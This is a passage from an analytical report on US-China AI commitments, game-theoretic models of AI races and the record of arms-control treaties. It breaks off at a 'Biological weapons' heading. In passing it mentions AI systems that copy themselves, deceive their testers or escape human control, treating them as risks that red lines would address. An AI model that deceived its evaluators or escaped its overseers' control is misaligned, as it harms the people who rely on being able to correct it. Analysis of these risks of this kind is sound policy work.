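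Triolo thinks the channel would also need dedicated technical staff to answer calls, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators. They would have to find out quickly whether the agents were still running, which networks they had reached and how to stop them. A diplomat could deliver the message but probably could not answer follow-up questions.

Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A country that receives enough detail to repair its systems might also learn a new way to attack. The staff could reduce this risk by agreeing on a short standard message that gives the time of the incident, the addresses the agents used and whether the agents had been stopped, but leaves out the technique.

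The two militaries have separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter if an AI-controlled drone or ship caused an accident, although the Chinese summary does not link it to AI.

A working channel would not enforce a red line, because a government could report an incident and still let the company carry on. But the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and they would need much the same definition to recognise a breach of a red line.

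### Military decisions

The newest and least certain commitment concerns military AI. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to Rediff (2026).

The first part of his statement covers any military decision, but the second covers only major actions. A nuclear strike or an invasion is clearly major, but a single drone strike or a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile may not be. "Involved" is also vague, because it could describe an officer who spends an hour examining a target or one who approves a new target every ten seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime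 pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make.

The Chinese account of the meeting quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions. VOA reported that neither government had included the military understanding in a written statement. Xi may well have agreed to it, since it resembles the promise he made to Biden. But without a text, Beijing could later reject Bessent's wording and nobody could prove it wrong. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

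Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition. This is plausible for nuclear weapons but less so for ordinary combat, where keeping a person in the loop slows a system down. Liao says the Chinese armed forces want AI partly to decide faster than their opponents. According to Frudd (2026, *Bessent*), the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand its use of AI and drones. Neither plan rules out human involvement, but both make it harder to keep.

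On 20 November, Trump went further than Bessent and announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if the rules would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The change of tone from his speech in Shenzhen the day before could mean that he accepts limits agreed with Xi but rejects any from an international body, or simply that he wanted something to announce after a trip with few results.

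### The commitments compared

The table gives each commitment in the closest available wording. "None stated" means that neither government has publicly described a check or a penalty.

| Date | Commitment | Who stated it | How anyone would check it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in writing | None stated | None stated |
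| May 2026 | Hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI | Bessent, then the Chinese foreign ministry | The public can see whether talks are announced | None stated |
| September 2026 | Exchange views on AI's "risks and benefits", with the next exchange by or in November | Both governments, in writing | As above | None stated |
| September 2026 | Establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | None stated, and a withheld warning could stay secret | None stated |
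| 10 November 2026 | Exchange methods for testing models before release | Bessent, as something he expected | None stated | None stated |
| 19 November 2026 | Humans "always" involved in military decisions, and no autonomy for AI in "major military actions" | Bessent, in an interview | None stated | None stated |
| 20 November 2026 | Agree on "joint guardrails" | Trump, at a press conference | Nothing to check yet | None stated |

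Most of the written commitments between the US and China are promises to talk. The exception is a commitment on nuclear weapons that neither government had much incentive to break.

### Agreements that lack the two powers

Other governments have asked for much more, but they cannot achieve it without Washington and Beijing. Neither the United States nor China has signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing of frontier models, for example. Almost all the companies that build those models are American or Chinese, so a testing rule adopted without the two governments would not cover their laboratories unless it also controlled access to foreign markets.

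The United Nations has created a scientific panel to assess evidence on AI and a global dialogue where governments can discuss it. Neither can oblige a state to do anything, but they could still help Washington and Beijing indirectly. After an incident, the panel could describe what happened, and because neither government controls it, each might find the panel's account easier to accept than its rival's.

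The talks on autonomous weapons are a more revealing comparison because both powers take part. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked states in 2023 to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that in November 2026 he was still saying that states must ban such weapons, which he called politically unacceptable. The talks produced only an extension, partly because they work by consensus and one government can block a result.

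The Shenzhen understanding covers much the same subject. If both presidents want humans involved in every military decision, their diplomats had an obvious place to put that in writing. Instead, the American delegation proposed five years of work on voluntary guidelines. The diplomats may not have had time to act on a conversation held that same month, but lack of time would not explain a failure to act at the next session.

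### Early red lines or substitutes for them

The nuclear commitment is already a red line, though an unverified one. The Shenzhen understanding could become one if the governments wrote it down and defined "major" and "involved". The dialogue and the incident channel are not red lines, because they forbid nothing. None of them covers the disputed Beijing lines, so an American or Chinese company could build a system that copies itself or deceives its testers without breaking any of these commitments.

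There is not much evidence yet that the talks make real limits less likely, though a sceptic could argue that they do, by letting both leaders look responsible while giving up almost nothing. Washington was already rejecting international control of AI in 2025, before the dialogue existed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship can currently support. If he is right, the two governments did not give up a stronger agreement to get this one. The sceptic's argument would be stronger if American officials began to cite the dialogue as a reason to reject inspections or binding limits.

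The record is too short to show whether either government would keep a commitment that went against its interests, but the talks have depended heavily on who is in office. The Biden-era dialogue did not continue when Trump returned, and the present one owes much to his friendship with Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have trouble while both men held power (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An AI company planning its next five years of research could reasonably expect any understanding between the two men to end within that time.

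Washington and Beijing's next chance to put an agreement in writing is the G20 summit, a meeting of the world's largest economies, in Miami in December. RIA Novosti reported on 5 December, in *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), that Trump has said Xi will attend. Patrick (2026) writes in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that Washington has cut back the summit's wider agenda and sees it largely as a backdrop for the two leaders. Any progress on AI is therefore more likely to come from their private meeting than from the G20 as a whole.

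AI safety will compete for time there with the chip dispute and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The leaders did agree in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship. The plan could include the military understanding in both languages and name the offices that will run the incident channel. Neither addition would require inspections or new laws, so leaving both out would suggest that the governments want even less from these commitments than they have announced.

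## What game theory and strategy exercises predict

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It implies that rival states can keep a red line under some conditions. If racing ahead is tempting and seems safe, states will break a mutual limit unless each expects the other to detect a violation quickly. They can keep the limit when racing could cause a disaster that hits both, as long as each trusts the other. Sceptics and campaigners disagree partly because they make different guesses about how likely that disaster is, and game theory cannot be used to determine that probability.

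### Racing in a single round

Sceptics usually have in mind the prisoner's dilemma, which the Dutch defence minister invoked in February. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this view. It summarises the usual argument, which is that "if we don't build it, then they will" and that this would be worse.

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to race or to restrain their AI development. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

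| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

State A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining if state B restrains, and 1 by racing and 0 by restraining if B races. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. Promising beforehand to restrain doesn't change the outcome, because neither state loses anything by breaking the promise.

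### Repeating the choice

Governments can review an agreement every few months, so a state that cheats today has to consider what its rival will do next. The discount factor, *d*, is the value a government puts today on one unit of payoff in the next round. A government with *d* = 0.9 values next round's payoff at 90% of the same payoff now. Impatience and a belief that the agreement will soon collapse both lower *d*.

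Suppose both states restrain until one of them races, and then both race forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A state that always restrains gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A cheater gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Restraint pays at least as well when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A moderately patient government would therefore keep the agreement if it expected its rival to notice cheating after one round. If cheating goes unseen for *k* rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes

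*d*ᵏ ≥ 0.5.

For *k* = 4, *d* must be at least about 0.84, and for *k* = 12 it must be at least about 0.94. In both cases, the government must value payoffs on the date the cheating is discovered at least half as much as payoffs today.

Restraint also breaks down if both sides know when the game will end. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both states race in it. Knowing this, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, notes that cooperation can survive if the number of rounds is infinite or unknown. Trump's term has a known end, but the American government will outlast it, and nobody knows when an AI race would finish.

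### A lead too large to punish

Repetition sustains restraint only because the cheater's payoff eventually drops from 5 to 1. That drop may never come if the cheater uses its hidden rounds to build AI that can disable the rival's defences. The cheater then keeps getting 5, and because 5/(1 − *d*) is larger than 3/(1 − *d*) for any *d*, restraint isn't worthwhile however patient the cheater is.

A decisive lead doesn't have to be certain to cause trouble. If there is a probability *q* that the cheater's lead becomes decisive before its rival notices, the condition for restraint is

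*d*ᵏ × (1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5.

With *d* = 0.9 and four hidden rounds, restraint survives only if *q* is below about 24%. If *q* is above 50%, restraint fails even for a perfectly patient government whose rival would notice cheating after one round. This is the sceptics' best argument, because it explains why AI might differ from trade, where a country can retaliate against a cheater years later. The argument depends on how quickly inspectors could find a secret project and whether any lead in AI would be decisive.

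### Adding a shared catastrophe

The payoffs so far leave out the danger that led scientists to propose red lines. Suppose racing by one or both states has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, such as a loss of control, that lowers each state's payoff by 20. Every payoff in the table except the two 3s then falls by 20*p*.

A state that races alone now gets 5 − 20*p*, compared with 3 if both states show restraint. Racing is still the better choice if *p* is below 0.1. Above 0.1, a state that expects its rival to show restraint does better by doing the same. But a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, because it faces the risk either way and gets 1 − 20*p* instead of −20*p*.

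This is a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, while each could catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and restraint is better for everyone. If *t* is the probability a state assigns to its rival's restraint, restraining pays when

*t* ≥ 1/(20*p* − 1).

| Probability of catastrophe | Lone racer's payoff | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
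|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | No level is enough |
| 5% | 4 | No level is enough |
| 10% | 3 | Complete certainty |
| 15% | 2 | 50% |
| 20% | 1 | 33% |
| 30% | −1 | 20% |

Just above the threshold, a state will restrain only if it is nearly certain that its rival is restraining too, but at 30% it can tolerate much more doubt. The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer doubled the probability of catastrophe, each state would restrain whenever *p* was above 0.1, whatever its rival did.

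### How the dispute over incentives becomes a dispute over risk

In this example, two advisers who disagree only about *p* could give opposite advice. An adviser who puts *p* at 2% sees a prisoner's dilemma and recommends racing, while one who puts it at 20% sees a stag hunt and recommends an agreement with inspections. Trump has called an AI takeover a "hoax", so he would presumably put *p* close to zero.

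Expert opinion does not settle whether the risk is high enough to make restraint possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. It cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or a permanent loss of control, but notes that median forecasts of extinction alone are often around 5%. In the example, restraint would be possible at 15% but not at 5%. These forecasts are also an imperfect guide to *p*, which measures only the danger that racing adds, because some of the danger researchers foresee might remain if both countries developed AI slowly.

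The threshold also depends on the other payoffs. If the loss from a catastrophe were 200 instead of 20, the threshold would fall from 10% to 1%. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 30%. Mutual restraint also requires both governments to put *p* above the threshold. If Washington put *p* at 5% and Beijing put it at 20%, Washington would race, and Beijing would then race as well.

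The payoffs also vary between red lines. A state might get only 2 for being the only one to break the line on weapons, which would make restraint stable even at *p* = 0, but 5 or more for being the only one to break the line on cyberattacks. Calling all red lines prisoner's dilemmas is therefore too broad, and negotiators have good reason to treat them separately.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. It models how much safety competing teams would sacrifice to win, but does not give them the option to stop racing.

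Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team dislikes a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

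If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/*μ*. Each extra chance of winning is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already has a 1/*n* chance of winning, and the cut makes that victory more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. The table applies the paper's formulas to a few cases.

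| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, while reducing enmity between them makes it safer. A higher *μ* also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more and teams gain less by cutting corners.

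Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety to compensate, and a leader will do the same to stay ahead if it can see a rival close behind. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams effectively didn't know even their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers now publish test scores within days of a release, which moves the race towards the riskier cases.

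This is a problem for supporters of inspections, because inspections would show each government how close its rival was. But the model doesn't include an agreement that inspections could protect. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make trust harder to build, and they suggest agreements as a way to escape the equilibrium. Their result is better read as a warning about what happens if an agreement collapses after both sides have opened their laboratories to inspectors.

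In the model, a disaster is also no worse than losing to a bitter rival. That is a strange assumption if the disaster might kill everyone, and it leaves out the main reason a state might prefer to stop.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make that reason central to *The Manhattan Trap*, which addresses Americans who want a government crash programme to build superintelligence before China does. They argue that this plan makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and states understand this. They accept both assumptions and try to show that the race would then be self-defeating.

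If China knows the American project will end China's nuclear deterrent, it has reason to attack the project before it finishes. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own country if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when losing control is most likely. Even a controlled system would give a few Americans enormous power over the rest, which might destroy the democracy the project was meant to defend.

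They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should show restraint if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff for mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50%.

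Katzke and Futerman also show how a government that fears losing control of superintelligence might still race to build it. Washington might, for example, see a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, it will build. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to 5% would reverse the decision.

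Their argument works well against someone who believes in a single decisive prize. It has less force against an official who only wants American AI to stay some months ahead, because that official need not expect any system to defeat China's armed forces or escape human control. Bessent seems closer to this position when he talks about growth and repaired software flaws. The argument can also seem to imply that nobody would race, since every rational government would see the danger, but companies in both countries are building more powerful systems with their governments' support.

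*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that wants to convince its rival that it would not use a decisive advantage to take away the rival's sovereignty. If the rival doubts this, it may start a war while it still can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. The threat of war could also discourage a state from cheating on an agreement, but relying on it would be dangerous.

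### Newer models

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly tries to find the point at which a race changes from one kind of game into the other. Abraham and colleagues study two countries that can develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most important tasks, at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra risk. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a probability *x* of winning. Acceleration is the dominant choice when

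(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 2.4. Any shared cost above 2.4 makes mutual restraint stable, though mutual acceleration remains stable too.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round and end the game, and until then the countries earn ordinary income from AI. Suppose the temptation to accelerate, after subtracting the risk, is 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as a normal pace earns at least about 0.11 more per round than cheating. If the chance is 50%, a normal pace has to earn at least 1 more. Agreements therefore become harder to keep as AGI seems closer, which is a good argument for negotiating early.

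In this model, a normal pace still leads to AGI and one country always gets it, so the results are more about speed than prohibitions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues do let states stop. They ask how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence must be, compared with the benefit of winning safely, before a state will pause if its rival also pauses. If that ratio is *C*, the state pauses when

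*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)) × *r* − 1.

In the formula, *W* is the advantage of winning, from 0 to 1; *s* is the probability that a racing winner avoids disaster, set at 0.85; *σ* is uncertainty about the technology; and *r* is the rival's chance of winning if both behave alike. For evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.6. A catastrophe would have to be 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, a condition easily met if it could kill everyone. Doubling *σ* lowers the figure to about 0.8, because states race less eagerly when they doubt that anyone can finish.

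At the higher level of certainty, evenly matched states pause regardless of what the other does only if *C* is above about 8.9. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, and each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. If *C* is below 1.6, they race.

States behave differently when one is far ahead. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning an even race, it will pause even if its rival races, because it still expects to win about 80% of the time. The rival will race unless *C* is above about 3.9, since cutting safety raises its chances from 5% to almost 20%. McGuire's argument about China implies the opposite, that a rival that is far behind would accept limits more readily. Which view is right depends on whether cutting safety can make up for a large gap. That seems doubtful for a country short of chips, because skipping safety tests would not relieve the shortage.

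Roussel and colleagues also claim that governments increasingly see AI as dangerous, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence for this is weak. They cite Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked, and the AI safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. That affiliation is a reason to check their reading of politics against what Washington and Beijing have done since, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

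### Inspections that reveal too much

Most of these models treat information about the rival as something states either have or lack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that obtaining it is the main obstacle. Arms races waste money that both sides could spend on something better, but limits are rare because inspections must show enough to prove that a state is complying without showing so much that they endanger it. At a seminar described in the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, Vaynman explained that the information that proves compliance can also reveal a country's other capabilities, or targets for an attack.

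The repeated game shows how this can prevent a deal. Suppose that inspections cost each state *v* per round in lost secrets, so mutual restraint is worth 3 − *v*. A cheater gets 5 − *v* until its rival finds out, and 1 afterwards. Restraint then holds when

*d*ᵏ ≥ 2/(4 − *v*).

When *d* is 0.9, light inspections that take eight rounds to detect cheating fail even if they cost nothing, because 0.9⁸ is only 0.43. Strict inspections that take two rounds work only if their cost, *v*, is below about 1.5. If *v* is 1.6, no stable agreement exists, even though both states would be better off with strict inspections and restraint than with a race. A stable agreement would then require a different method, for example one that detects cheating in four rounds and costs less than about 0.95.

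Limits on cyber capabilities are especially hard to verify. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out that a digital weapon loses most of its value once the other side knows about it, whereas inspectors can count explosives without making them less destructive. It adds that great powers have not accepted nuclear inspections as intrusive as those that smaller countries undergo.

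Arms control is also harder when a technology has civilian uses. According to Katzke and Futerman's summary of *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), arms control is most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian versions of a technology and when the technology is not part of everyday economic life. General-purpose AI meets neither condition well, because the same model may write software for a bank and find weaknesses in a power station.

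Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would be easier to identify, since it would need the largest data centres and could be kept separate from military computers. This is plausible while training needs enormous sites, but they concede that it would be less plausible if developers could spread the work across many smaller ones.

### An agreement that weakens with time

An agreement that works when it is signed may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that pause frontier AI while their stock of chips keeps growing. A country that secretly restarted after two years would have far more computing power than one that cheated on the first day, so it would advance faster and leave its rival less time to respond.

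In the main example, computing power doubles every six months, and the trailing country starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped advancing, because it could no longer copy the leader's new discoveries. If both countries comply for a year, the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months, and after two years it falls to 5.7 months, even though neither country has built a better model.

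Gan combines this with a game in which mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a successful secret advance 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. Since 1.0 is more than 0.6, a country that discovers cheating in time will restart its own programme, and the threat to do so is credible. To deter cheating, the chance of timely discovery has to be at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%.

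That figure is encouragingly low. But a country that did cheat under such an arrangement would succeed 68% of the time, which may be far too often for a government that fears the result.

As the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to pay for more monitoring to keep the chance at 32%. After 18.9 months, in this example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the price of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, and doubling the price prevents an agreement from the start. If both countries do verified safety research during the pause, the period grows from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

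If the country behind had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up sooner, in 4.4 months, and deterrence would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement that also slowed data centre construction would last longer, because the catch-up time shrinks as computing power grows.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so these dates are not forecasts. The example also treats being overtaken as a decisive defeat, even though in the same calculations a country that cheats at the start and overtakes the paused leader still loses the race to top-level AI once the leader restarts. The monitoring cost includes only resources and omits the loss of secrets that worries Coe and Vaynman, so real agreements could be harder to sustain than the example suggests.

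Red lines should be designed so that response times get shorter over the life of an agreement. Consistent with this, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much a state would improve its chance of winning by defecting first, and choosing one that keeps that improvement small.

### What people did in strategy exercises

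Game-theoretic models assume that players calculate correctly, while strategy exercises show what people do when they are confused, hurried or suspicious. In Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play.

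Players reached international agreements but found it hard to trust them. Deception was common even after they had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety. Governments usually brought about cooperation by nationalising their companies or forming partnerships with them. Companies generally stressed safety when speaking to governments, but often gave it a lower priority among themselves.

Spying was widespread in the exercises, and theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. A country that restrains its own laboratories to comply with a red line may still hold models that its rival wants to steal. Teams also often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so no single winner emerged. If that happened in reality, a country would be less likely to gain the decisive lead that makes cheating attractive in theory.

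The races still often ended badly. The losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, much as Katzke and Futerman would expect. Players sometimes fought over Taiwan earlier in the game, which disrupted chip supplies but only slowed AI development. American elections also interrupted long-term plans, while players representing China tended to reduce risk more consistently.

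Good outcomes almost always required coordination between rivals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that the best outcomes often depend on an agreement that guarantees the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. A state that expects to survive its rival's success has less to fear from restraint, which fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where lower enmity reduces the danger.

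The exercises are better at suggesting what could go wrong than at measuring how often it would. The lessons come from three lead facilitators, whom an independent expert questioned about games they had run. Their summary uses words such as "often" and "generally" instead of counts. The game is also partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risk, so its players learn about dangers that a real cabinet might ignore. That should make cooperation easier, which makes the frequent deception more worrying. But players may lie more freely than diplomats, because they have no reputation to protect after the game ends.

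### Why the payoffs of real governments remain unknown

Analysts can't observe how much Xi or Trump would give up to win an AI race, so they have to assume the payoffs in their models. Raising the payoff for a country that races while the other holds back from 5 to 9 may change the result, and analysts who choose different values can't prove each other wrong. The models are most useful for making people state such assumptions openly.

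The models also treat each country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that leaders play a domestic game at the same time, in which winning the next election may matter more than a risk ten years away. Companies don't always do what governments choose, and the models leave out accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that domestic uncertainty after a change of leadership or during social unrest can create an opportunity for arms control. A model with fixed payoffs would not capture this effect.

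A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and the mathematics alone does not determine which will occur. That depends on what each government believes about the other, and their behaviour gives only partial clues. A government that preferred mutual restraint would have reason to offer inspections of its own laboratories, so that its rival could see it was holding back. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly done this. They may prefer to race, or they may want restraint but fear what the inspectors would learn.

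## What the record of past treaties shows

Rival governments have accepted binding limits on dangerous technologies and sometimes kept them for decades. They did so most reliably when each could see what the other was doing and neither badly wanted what the treaty banned. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks meets neither condition. Some limits that began with scientists later became law, but those laws usually covered a single country or banned less than the scientists wanted.

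### How often treaties work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined earlier research on whether treaties achieve their aims. The team searched 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically, Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, only 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the final analysis covered 53 treaties.

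Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what they were meant to do. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. Some treaties may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child is linked to an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

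The team also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's institutions, seemed to make treaties more effective. Their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the researchers planned this comparison before they saw the results, so the finding is less likely to be a coincidence. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that a new treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort without an enforcement mechanism.

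If the review is right, an AI agreement that relied on audits and published reports without penalties would probably achieve little. But the review is weaker evidence about AI red lines than its title suggests. It included only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the American and Soviet missile treaties, the closest precedents for a deal between Washington and Beijing. Statistical methods could also miss the value of a treaty that prevented a single nuclear war, because there would be almost nothing to measure. And governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make penalties look more effective than they are.

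The review gives some support to starting with a small group of countries. Treaties tended to have less effect when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Treaties from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not.

At least one well-studied voluntary code also has a poor record. Four years after the World Health Organization adopted a code on recruiting health workers from abroad, researchers asked informed people in four rich countries what had changed. Most said the code had not significantly changed policy, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*.

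### Easy promises and hard ones

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, so treaties look much better on compliance than on effectiveness. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain that governments may comply because the treaties ask little of them. They imagine a school board member who judges orchestras by counting mistakes at concerts. One district's orchestra has lost 75% of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than its rival, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra switched to easier music.

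Governments also rarely spend years negotiating a limit that they expect to break, so most existing treaties are ones that states find easy to keep. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty can survive without enforcement because no state gains much by cheating.

In one illustration, two countries both charge tariffs of 100%. Both would gain from a mutual cut, but as the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two rounds of renewed high tariffs is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even a permanent punishment could not deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

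Real treaties fit this pattern fairly well. The 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers roughly where they already were. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let each side's total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. When governments made trade rules much stricter, they also strengthened the penalties. Under the old trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. Under the WTO, sanctions go ahead unless every member objects. Trade is also the field where Hoffman and colleagues found treaties that worked.

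Chayes and Chayes (1993) had taken the opposite view in *On Compliance*, arguing that states generally tend to keep their agreements and that most failures come from unclear wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. They therefore expected clearer rules, practical help and more transparency to do more good than sanctions, which governments rarely use and which seldom work. In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, Chayes and Chayes also argued that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because a violation brings less benefit once others discover it. They thought a treaty needs only an acceptable overall level of compliance.

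This advice suits accidents much better than deliberate cheating. In an accident such as the attack on Hugging Face, a government may not know what a company on its soil has done. "Acceptable" compliance is also a better standard for pollution, where the harm builds up gradually, than for engineered pathogens, where a single violation could do unacceptable harm.

The missile treaties of 1987 and 1991 are difficult for Downs and colleagues to explain because they made deep cuts without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system that would have kept building weapons no longer existed, so the cuts may have been shallower than they look. That is a reasonable account of the 1991 treaty, but the Soviet Union signed the 1987 treaty four years before it dissolved.

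### Biological weapons

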